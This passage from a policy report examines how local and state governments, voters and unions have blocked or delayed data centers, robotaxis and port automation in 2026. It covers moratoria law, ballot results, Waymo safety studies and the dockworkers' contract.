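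Residents have little say in the engineering studies, but in some states they elect the utility commissioners. Georgia's Democrats won a third seat on the five-member Public Service Commission in November 2026, which gave them control of it for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). One new commissioner called for a data center moratorium within two days of the election (WSB-TV, *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium*, 2026).

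Some developers build their own gas-fired power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. They need air permits from a state environmental agency, as do projects with large backup generators. Opponents can comment on a draft permit and, in many states, ask for a formal hearing. The first steps can be quick. Inside Climate News' *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026) mentions an application for generators in Dallas that reached the Texas regulator on October 6, 2026, and passed an engineer's initial review three days later.

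Cities, counties and state legislatures grant tax abatements. A project can legally go ahead without one, but the added cost may lead the developer to build elsewhere. A council that can't refuse a building may therefore still be able to deter the developer by refusing an abatement.

Developers usually pursue several of these approvals at once, so the total time is less than the sum of the stages. A four-month dispute over a site plan matters little if the grid connection is still years away, but it can be expensive for a developer that has its power supply ready and has promised a customer an opening date.

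### Why one refusal can be enough

Opponents can stop a data center by blocking any one of the approvals it needs. Suppose a project needs six approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each. If the decisions were independent, it would have about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of getting all six. In practice the chance is higher because the decisions are linked. For example, a town that welcomes the rezoning will probably supply the water too. Developers can also appeal, redesign the project or apply again, but each attempt costs money and gives opponents another date to organize around.

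The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often get their way over much larger groups. Each member of a small group stands to gain or lose enough to make acting worthwhile. In a large group, each person's share of the benefit is tiny, and they receive it whether or not they help. A family living next to a data center site may expect years of noise and a lower price for its house, which is reason enough to attend a four-hour meeting. Someone in another state who uses a chatbot would benefit slightly from the data center, but would not travel to Coweta County to speak for it.

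Olson's theory also applies to the developer, the landowner and the construction unions, a small group with a great deal to gain. It predicts a contest between this group and the local objectors while most of the beneficiaries take no part, but it doesn't predict which group will win. The developer has more money, but the officials who decide on zoning need votes from people who live nearby.

For *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns and matched the speakers to voter records. Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, homeowners and long-standing residents. About 63% opposed the housing projects under discussion, and about 15% supported them. Opponents also delayed projects by asking for another traffic study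 or threatening to sue, which cost the developer money even if the board eventually approved the project.

The Massachusetts speakers didn't represent the public very well, since the state's voters had chosen to keep its affordable housing law in a 2010 referendum. But according to most polls, most people who skip data center hearings also oppose a data center in their area, and opponents usually win easily when towns vote on the question. The book helps explain how a few neighbors can delay a project for months. It is less useful for explaining why councils reject data centers, because a council that followed majority opinion would often reject them too.

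### What a moratorium can do

The legal purpose of a moratorium is to keep things as they are while officials write permanent rules. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota expressly authorize local moratoria by statute. Elsewhere, a town may have to rely on its general power to protect public health and safety, and state courts disagree about how far that power extends.

The Legal 500 describes several ways a developer can challenge a moratorium. The developer can argue that the council lacked the authority to impose it or failed to give proper notice. It can also argue that the council used the wrong kind of measure, since many courts hold that a council can't suspend an ordinance (a local law) by passing a resolution. A moratorium may also be open to challenge if it defines "data center" so broadly that it covers a local business's server room.

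Courts also consider how long a moratorium lasts. They often accept one of up to a year if the town is really using the time to study the subject and write rules. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a "taking", a seizure of property for which the government owes compensation. It added that moratoria of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. Several data center moratoria are longer than that. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031.

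Marietta, Georgia, adopted two data center moratoria in a row. The first, a six-month pause, was due to expire at the end of 2026, but the city's new rules would not be finished by then, partly because Georgia Tech had pulled out of a plan to advise on them. The council adopted a second pause for all of 2027. Mayor Steve Tumlin told Jackson (2026), in *Marietta delays data center decisions until 2028*, that the city could not just extend the first pause, and that his main worry was a lawsuit if the city had no clear need for more time. He said "We'd lose that lawsuit" if the council rejected a developer simply out of dislike.

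Tumlin's remark reflects a legal distinction between general rules and decisions on individual permits. When a council adopts a general rule, such as a moratorium, judges treat it as a legislature and accept fairly thin evidence. When it decides on one developer's permit, judges often treat it more like a court and expect substantial evidence. If the record contains only speculation and unsupported complaints from neighbors, a judge can overturn a refusal. Three hundred people angrily objecting over water at a hearing may persuade a council to pass a moratorium, but the council could lose in court if it refused a permit on that basis alone.

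The developer's strongest argument is usually that it had already acquired a vested right, meaning its project was far enough along that the government can't fairly change the rules. States differ on how far along a project must be. Some require the developer to have begun physical work, even if it owns the land and holds a permit. This requirement is difficult for data center developers, who spend heavily on land, engineering and utility agreements long before construction starts.

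Courts have not yet decided many of these questions for data centers. In June 2026 a developer sued Eagan, Minnesota, over a moratorium on large electrical service, arguing that only the state utility commission can regulate electricity demand. Developers have also sued Hill County, Texas, and Urbana, Ohio, in federal court. According to The Legal 500, an outright, permanent ban would almost certainly fail as an illegal exclusion of a lawful business. Towns have adopted such bans anyway, so courts may soon have to rule on them.

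### Aurora, Colorado

A moratorium usually comes too late to stop the project that provoked it, as residents of Aurora, a city next to Denver, learned in 2026. Vantage Data Centers wanted to build a 500-megawatt facility called Trident on 108 acres near homes in the city's northeast. OUT FRONT Magazine (2026) reports that it would have been the largest data center announced in Colorado and the company stood to receive up to $39 million in city tax rebates.

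In August the Aurora City Council rejected a six-month moratorium and asked the city manager to write new regulations within 35 days, according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council votes against moratorium on new data centers*. Mayor Mike Coffman cast the deciding vote against the pause. He changed his mind after visiting the Trident site, but a second attempt failed six to five in October, according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council refuses to reconsider vote for moratorium on data centers*.

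Even a successful vote would not have stopped Trident. Council member Curtis Gardner pointed out that Vantage had use by right and that its application was already in the queue. Neighbors kept objecting, and by one resident's count their public comments filled more than 171 pages in three weeks. Vantage then offered to look for a site farther from homes. Denver7's *Vantage asks Aurora to freeze new data center rules* reports that the company wanted at least 90 days for the search and no new city rules on data centers in the meantime. Coffman replied that "the answer is a resounding NO".

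On November 23, shortly before the council met, Vantage dropped the site. The council then voted unanimously for a moratorium on data centers in much of the city, but not on undeveloped land farther east. The moratorium lasts until September 30, 2027, unless the city adopts permanent rules sooner.

Vantage dropped the Trident site even though the law was on its side. In a statement printed in Denver7's *Vantage drops plans for Trident data center site after community concerns*, the company said it was responding to residents and was still examining other sites. It may also have had commercial reasons to avoid a longer dispute. It was counting on tax rebates from the city, and one council member was preparing an ordinance to keep data centers at least 750 feet from homes. The residents kept the data center off that site, but Vantage may still build the same capacity elsewhere in Colorado.

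Within days, neighbors learned that Microsoft had applied to build a data center of roughly 385,000 square feet nearby. According to city documents described in CBS News' *Aurora's plan to have no new data centers in the Colorado city* (2026), Microsoft, which owns the land, first applied in October and revised its application on November 20, though some reports said it had filed hours before the moratorium took effect. The city started its official review on November 23, a few hours before the council voted. If Aurora treats the application as it would have treated Trident's, the moratorium won't stop it.

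Aurora passed its moratorium as a resolution. If Colorado's courts require an ordinance to suspend zoning rules, a developer could challenge the moratorium in court for that reason. Its length, about ten months, looks fairly safe from legal challenge.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely cited counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. That was the highest quarterly total the group had recorded. It was also close to the group's total for all of 2025, which was roughly $156 billion according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026).

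Data Center Watch's total then fell by almost half, to 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) relays these figures from Bloomberg. Despite the headline, the count again includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones.

Opposition had not obviously weakened in the meantime. By the second quarter, Data Center Watch knew of 843 opposition groups, in every state except Hawaii. Developers may have become more careful about where they applied. Some towns were also acting before anyone asked to build there. Harpersville, Alabama, for example, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities. Counts of blocked projects don't include those that developers never propose because of a moratorium.

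Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports to clients, so outsiders can't easily check how it decides whether opposition caused a delay. Developers that drop a project for other reasons may also prefer to say they listened to the community.

### Statewide pauses

New York became the first state with a statewide data center moratorium on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed one by executive order. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium bill on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Under the order, the state's environmental department will not issue discretionary permits to data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. The order exempts applications that the department has already deemed complete (SiliconANGLE, *New York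 becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026) and data centers built for manufacturing, research, education or health care (Rockland County Business Journal, *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One Year Moratorium*, 2026). State officials are meant to use the time to assess data centers' environmental effects and set common standards.

Texas matters more to the industry because it has over a fifth of the country's planned capacity. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had courted data centers for years, ordered an audit of projects seeking a grid connection and paused new approvals. He called it a pause on all new data centers, but the grid operator, ERCOT, said it could stop only those requesting at least 75 megawatts. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the pause also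 left out projects with their own power plants and parts of the state outside ERCOT's grid. On September 21, Abbott closed some of these gaps by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT finished the audit.

The agency continued to issue permits. The watchdog groups FracTracker and Public Citizen searched its records and found that it had taken 35 actions on data center projects in the following weeks. In 14 cases it had only assigned an engineer or put an application on a fast track, and in three it had published a notice. But it had also approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects and certified emissions estimates for seven. Abbott's press secretary said that no agency had approved any permits.

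TCEQ kept issuing permits after the order partly because it handled some applications through an automated filing system that didn't pick out data centers. Texas Public Radio's *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026) reports that Public Citizen identified at least 16 permits issued after the order, and that the agency then shut the system down and required paper applications so that staff could read them. TCEQ eventually suspended 17 construction approvals, according to Mesa's *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026). The 35 actions, 16 permits and 17 suspensions overlap, so they can't be added together.

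Texas's pause was therefore real, but some data center applications still got through, and for the first few weeks the state depended on outside groups to notice them. A governor can announce a halt in one letter, but to enforce it, an agency has to work out which of its many routine applications, such as those covering runoff from a building site, are for data centers.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

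In the midterm elections, residents of 38 cities, counties and other local jurisdictions voted directly on data centers, according to The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Edgewater, Florida, voters wrote a ban into the city charter. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's planned $1 billion data center there, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

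After the election, Ballotpedia, an organization that records American elections, listed 41 measures in ten states and found that 40 had gone against the industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centers. The news service Stateline reported that 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading. According to the Free Press Journal, Stateline's figure dates from late on election night, before officials had counted about a dozen more measures.

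Timing accounts for most of the difference, but the trackers also used different lists. Thirty-three measures and a dozen uncounted ones make about 45, more than Ballotpedia's 41. Ruddock counts votes in 13 states instead of ten. According to Mesa, Ballotpedia's result of 40 out of 41 still stood on November 28. It is the better figure because it isn't a partial count.

Some of the measures banned data centers, while others imposed a temporary pause, limited energy use or required a public vote before construction. A few only advised officials to act. Capital B, a news organization that covers Black communities, reports that voters in all the places except Harwood banned construction or halted planned facilities. That overstates the results if some of the measures were advisory. Across the measures, 77% of voters sided with opponents of data centers, even though the campaign group Data Center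 Resistance estimates that the industry and its allies outspent the opponents by about 100 to 1. But Capital B also reports that citizens' petitions produced more than half of the measures, so the votes took place mostly where opponents were already well organized. A typical American town might have given a closer result.

Elections for governor may have larger effects, because governors appoint regulators and can order state agencies to stop issuing permits. Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. Data Center Watch counts 12 supporters of a ban or moratorium among 34 winning candidates for governor, according to the Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* finds nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed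 a pause. Those states hold 41% of planned US capacity, according to the company's project tracker. Much of that capacity could escape a pause, since most pauses affect only projects that still need approval.

The winning candidates also meant different things by a pause. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a "conditional moratorium" that would end for developers who use union labor, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. She hasn't said whether she would impose it by executive order, and Republicans still control both chambers of Ohio's legislature.

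### Texas and Georgia since the election

Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift his pause right after the election. His office told TCEQ on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and the agency had resumed normal permit reviews by November 16. ERCOT had not yet published its findings, which it aimed to release on December 10. One of the first approvals went to a 750-megawatt gas plant for a SpaceX data center in the Rio Grande Valley. The separate pause on large grid connections remained in force, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

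Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She can replace Abbott's orders and choose who chairs the utility commission and TCEQ. John Hall, who leads an environmental research center in Houston, says extending the moratorium is largely within her authority (Texas Public Radio, *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026). Ending tax breaks and giving communities a say over siting will probably require new laws, and Republicans hold the state Senate.

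A deal is plausible, because 23 senators from both parties already support repealing the data center tax exemption. New laws would generally take effect on September 1, 2027. Developers with state approval face less risk, because Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects the state has already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

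Georgia had no statewide pause before the election. Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms says she will sign an executive order for one, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether such a policy would survive a legal challenge. Marietta's mayor said her promise was part of his reason for adopting the second moratorium.

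### When higher governments overrule a town

Local governments have only the powers their state gives them, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to stop them from using a power that is in dispute. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, were considering a moratorium when a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action. They voted the proposal down, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). No court had ruled on the county's authority, but a small county can't lightly risk the cost of losing a lawsuit. Saline Township, Michigan, faced a similar risk when it settled with the developers who had sued it.

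States can also move the decision to another body. Utah law exempts land in the project areas of a state agency, the Military Installation Development Authority, from county and municipal land-use ordinances. Neighbors who want to block construction there have to persuade the agency's board instead of a council they elect.

The federal government has been more reluctant to override local control of data centers than state regulation of AI software. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft legislation that would override many state AI laws. The order told them not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, except through permitting reforms that apply generally. Trump has strongly supported data center construction, so the exemption suggests that his administration saw a political risk in taking decisions about data centers away from states and towns.

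## Robotaxis and robots are visible but often beyond local control

Robotaxis can be used to test the access claim because the same car operates under different rules in different cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million trips a week in 15 US cities.

### California

Two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, regulate driverless cars in California. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* explains that cities can't approve or deny the service, or adjust it to local conditions. In San Diego, the transit system's board voted in 2026 to oppose the spread of driverless vehicles without local oversight, but in August the commission gave Waymo permission to expand there. In September the city council unanimously asked the state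 to let cities decide, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026).

Opposition in San Diego therefore persisted even though the city had no veto. As in Ontario's dispute over wind turbines, opponents targeted the level of government that had made the decision. But a council risks little by passing a resolution, and some members who voted for this one might still have let Waymo in if the choice had been theirs.

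Organized workers have also struggled to restrict self-driving trucks in California. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed bills to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

The state does use its own power over robotaxis. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction zone on November 5, and that another tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because people work in those zones.

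Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after several failed to recognize construction zones and ramp closures. It resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The DMV will lift its freeway ban when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

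The DMV's explanation doesn't mention the complaints from San Diego, and the agency has generally helped Waymo grow. A year earlier, it had opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to the company, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Visibility may have added some pressure, since a video of the highway patrol incident spread widely on social media, but the construction zone incidents gave the DMV enough reason to act without the video.

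Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin while it evaluated its performance, though its cars continued to use ordinary streets. One state agency's decision thus affected service in three other states.

### Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia allows companies to test driverless cars only with a person behind the wheel, so Waymo can't carry passengers without a driver unless the council changes the law. In May 2026, council member Charles Allen introduced a bill to do that. It included fees of about $6 million per operator, a tax of 15 cents a mile and a retraining fund for drivers.

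The bill's hearing on July 13 drew 81 witnesses besides government officials. One of them, Crystal Middleton, works nine-hour shifts as a security officer and then drives for Uber and Lyft for another five or six hours. WTOP's *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026) quotes her saying that she needs the money for groceries and her phone bill. Disabled witnesses told the council that driverless cars would let them travel more easily. Waymo promised to expand its local workforce from dozens to hundreds.

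Allen rewrote the bill to address labor's objections. According to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*, the new version capped driverless vehicles at 800 across all companies and gave rideshare drivers the right to organize, which federal law generally doesn't give them.

Despite the concessions, the council's transportation committee split 3–3 in November, and the tie killed the bill. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George, who voted against it, said the technology was still in a test phase and that the city "cannot be a guinea pig". Another opponent, Zachary Parker, raised the effect on existing jobs. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, which favors robotaxis, argues that jobs were the main reason for the defeat.

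Opponents also cited motorcades, protests and pedestrians, not just labor rights, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. The article reports that the members who voted no would like to see driverless cars in the city eventually. Lewis George said she wanted her administration to work with Allen on a better plan, so the defeat may only delay driverless cars.

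### Minneapolis

Minnesota's legislature had set no rules for robotaxis when Waymo began testing in Minneapolis, so the city council tried to write its own. On October 1, 2026, it voted 7–6 to require a "human monitor" with a driver's license in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. Companies would have had to pay the monitor at least the minimum wage, which would have wiped out much of what they save by not employing a driver. Waymo called the ordinance "a de facto ban".

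Supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance openly wanted to protect jobs. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares* quotes Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, saying that it was about public safety and protecting immigrant workers from automation.

Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. In a letter, he mentioned disabled residents whose drivers had canceled rides because of a wheelchair or a service animal (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*). He also complained that the council had ignored emergency response, insurance and privacy. The council got seven of the nine votes it needed to override him (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*).

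Across the river, St. Paul's council avoided a similar confrontation by voting 7–0 to study the effects of driverless cars before writing any rules. Mass Transit reports that the study will also cover what authority the city has to license and regulate them.

### New York City

New York City has kept Waymo out without passing a ban. The company had been testing eight cars in Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn, with people at the wheel, until its permits expired on March 31, 2026. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?*, the tests had no reported crashes, and officials had not indicated whether they would renew the permits.

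Commercial service without a driver would also need a change in state law. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalizing robotaxi pilots in the state outside New York City. She withdrew the plan a month later, after an outcry. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's exclusion to local politicians, labor unions and the taxi lobby.

The city's drivers have an ally in Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance helped elect him, and in 2021 he joined its hunger strike for relief from the debts many taxi drivers owed, according to The Independent's *Robotaxis could be coming to New York City*. The Transport Workers Union has also opposed Waymo, citing cars that got in the way of emergency crews and the threat to jobs.

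### A tie in one city and a majority in another

Opponents in Washington won with only half the votes on a committee because they just had to block a change in the law. In Minneapolis, opponents had a majority of the council but lost because they needed to change the law.

| Place | If nobody acts | What opponents needed | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Companies with state permits operate | Action by a state agency | Service on city streets, none on freeways |
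| Washington, D.C. | Cars need a human driver | Three of six committee votes | No driverless service |
| Minneapolis | No state or city robotaxi rules | A council majority and the mayor, or nine of 13 votes | Waymo preparing to launch |
| New York City | No commercial driverless service | No change in state law | No service and no testing |

Where the law already forbids driverless service, opponents can win by preventing a vote or tying one. This is true in Massachusetts, as it is in New York. State law didn't allow self-driving cars when Teamsters and other unions rallied outside a hearing in Cambridge, and the unions wanted to keep it that way (Boston 25 News, 2026).

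Minneapolis is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Frey talked about the need to "legalize" the technology, according to Fox 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), so the city may yet pass its own rules before Waymo opens to the public. The result also depended on one person, since a mayor with different views could have signed the ordinance and made Minneapolis an example of successful resistance.

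These outcomes don't correspond to how often residents see the cars. New York had only eight test vehicles, while San Franciscans see robotaxis every day. *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* (Sayers, 2026) mentions a 2025 poll by the political group GrowSF in which about two-thirds of San Francisco respondents supported the cars. Familiarity may have reassured them, or Waymo may have started in a city unusually open to robotaxis.

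### Organized drivers

Mancur Olson's theory of small groups with a lot at stake fits drivers well. A robotaxi does one recognizable job, so the people who do it now can see what might replace them. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the Taxi Workers Alliance, told Nessen (2026) in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* that driverless cars are a threat to "the idea of this job at all."

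Rideshare drivers are usually independent contractors, who find it hard to unionize. In Washington, they relied partly on an existing union, 32BJ SEIU, which represents cleaners, security officers and airport workers and says many of its members also drive for Uber or Lyft. The union was a leading opponent of Allen's bill, so the bill's opponents could draw on its existing staff, members and relationships with the council.

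In Minneapolis, rideshare drivers had won minimum pay rates from the council two years earlier. Supporters of the human monitor ordinance said nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers worked in the city, according to Mass Transit's *MN*. Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026) gives an estimate of about 35,000 gig workers in the District, but that figure isn't limited to drivers.

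It is uncertain how much drivers have already lost. WTOP's *Future of driverless vehicles, robotaxis to be debated by DC Council* (2026) quotes a union news release claiming that Waymo took nearly 30% of San Francisco's rideshare market in 20 months, and that drivers' pay had fallen in most cities with driverless cars. The unions were campaigning against the bill at the time, and pay could have fallen for other reasons, such as changes in the companies' commissions.

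Some of the people who stood to benefit from robotaxis were also organized, unlike the chatbot users who would gain slightly from a distant data center. Blind people have a strong reason to attend a hearing on robotaxis because they can't drive, and disability groups attended hearings in Washington and Minneapolis. Frey used their testimony to help justify his veto.

### The safety record

Opponents in all these disputes raised safety concerns, but the best evidence mostly contradicts their general claim that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

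The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, published the main outside study, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Companies must report even minor incidents involving driverless cars, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the records comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of the driverless crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

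Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

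Waymo's analysis covers more driving and gives a more favorable result. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver and calculated 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about three such crashes, compared with 58 under the company's benchmark. The crash data come from federally required reports, so outsiders can check part of the calculation, but Waymo chose the benchmark and the adjustments.

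Both analyses have gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the number of people who can be hurt in a crash. Neither analysis measures how well Waymo drives on freeways, because the IIHS study covers a period before Waymo's driverless cars used freeways and Waymo's human benchmarks exclude them. Waymo's claims about its record on city streets and the DMV's claims about construction zones can therefore both be right.

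Crash rates also miss some of what opponents complain about, such as cars that block ambulances or drive past road crews without hitting anyone. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several passed school buses that had their stop signs out. Such incidents could matter a great deal even while the overall crash rate stays low.

Publicized crash counts can give a worse impression than crash rates do. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). *California to Waymo* (2026), in the trucking trade publication Land Line, reported that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026. Because that count doesn't account for how many miles each company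 drove, it mainly shows that Waymo has the most cars.

A dispute in New York shows that safety evidence may have little effect on the outcome. In July 2026 a research team at Hunter College, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, published a report claiming that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. The team retracted it after Waymo identified serious errors. The corrected version found 62% fewer injury crashes for Waymo. Schwartz said he now expected the cars to prove safer than professional drivers, but he still worried about what would happen when ten companies wanted to enter the market. Desai's objection was about jobs, which safer robotaxis don't address. But if robotaxis are safer, the policy she wants may lead to injuries in crashes that a driverless car would have avoided.

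### Attacks on machines

A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set an empty Waymo robotaxi on fire in February 2024, and protesters burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025. The Los Angeles protests were about immigration raids, and the cars were expensive, unoccupied and close at hand, so those attacks are poor evidence of anger at automation.

English farm laborers had a more direct grievance against threshing machines, which separated grain from straw and replaced work that had kept many of them employed through the winter. They destroyed the machines in the Swing riots of the early 1830s. In "Rage against the Machines" (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested how far the machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements for farms and equipment to identify parishes with threshing machines, then compared these with records of the riots.

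Parishes with the machines had more riots. The machines may have spread in places that were already troubled, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil to predict where they were adopted. Heavy soils suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, and soil type was fixed long before the unrest. Adoption predicted from soil was still associated with riots. The effect was smaller where laborers could find other work, and larger where the enclosure of common land had made them poorer.

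The study is good evidence that a labor-saving machine can draw unrest to the place where people use it. It can't separate the effect of seeing the machine from the effect of losing work, because both occurred in the same parish. The differences between parishes suggest that losing work mattered, since a machine was just as visible where laborers had other jobs available.

Most of these laborers had no vote and no union. Even so, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines didn't return on their former scale after the riots. Farmers had reason to fear for their barns, and hand threshing was still affordable. Violence gave the laborers a kind of veto, but the government hanged 19 people and transported hundreds to Australia in response.

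### Robots on private property

Some local governments restrict delivery robots on sidewalks, but they seldom control the robots inside a warehouse. A planning board may consider a warehouse's size and truck traffic, but once the building is open, the company can usually replace workers with machines without seeking the board's approval again.

Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. That October, The New York Times reported that, according to internal documents, Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and didn't represent its overall hiring plans. The Times also reported that the company had considered taking part in more community events to improve its image, and avoiding the words "automation" and "AI" when discussing robots.

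Amazon's warehouse robots are physical, but the public rarely sees them. Jobs that Amazon never advertises are as hard to trace as those lost to office software, and most of the company's US warehouse workers have no union contract. Because visibility, traceable job losses and union contracts are all largely missing, the lack of protest doesn't show which matters most.

### The dockworkers' contract

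Ports are also closed to the public, but dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts still limited automation there. Few voters ever see a container crane at work, and no city council votes on whether a terminal can automate one.

Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike on October 1, 2024, at ports from Maine to Texas. The strike ended after three days, when employers offered a 62% raise over six years, but the two sides left automation for later talks. President-elect Donald Trump publicly supported the union in December. Negotiators reached a deal in January 2025, a week before the extended contract was due to expire, and members ratified it the following month.

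The contract runs until September 2030. It continues an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, but lets employers introduce some semi-automated machinery on terms that protect jobs.

The dockworkers could obtain this because so much trade has to pass through the ports where they work. Shipping companies can divert some cargo to the West Coast, but they can't divert half a continent's worth at short notice. But if rideshare drivers went on strike in a city with robotaxis, many passengers would take a robotaxi instead, so drivers need a city council or a state legislature to act for them.

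Control of a port doesn't determine what a union will ask for. A different dockworkers' union, on the West Coast, had similar bargaining power but used it to obtain compensation. It accepted the employers' right to automate in its 2008 contract, which also covered pay and benefits, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have automated terminals.

### Three separate causes

The rules on permission to operate have the clearest effect on the outcome. The cars and the arguments were much the same in Washington and Minneapolis, but opponents in Washington only had to prevent a change in the law. San Diego's officials could not change the outcome even though they were united.

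Organization matters too, but organized workers also need a government decision they can influence or work they can stop. Unions spoke for drivers in every city where a vote was close. The California Teamsters were also organized, but they failed when the governor refused to sign their bills. Dockworkers didn't need a government permission process because they could stop the work themselves.

The effect of visibility is harder to assess because people can picture a robotaxi wherever they live, so comparing cities doesn't show how they would have reacted to something they couldn't picture. The port contract shows that workers can limit a technology the public hardly sees if they can see it themselves and have the power to stop work. Visibility probably matters more when opponents have to win over people whose jobs aren't at stake, as in most fights over data centers.

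## Why software automation meets few public stopping points

Suppose a mail-order furniture company employs 400 people to answer customers' calls and messages and wants an AI agent to take over some of the work. Several people must agree first, but none of them holds public office.

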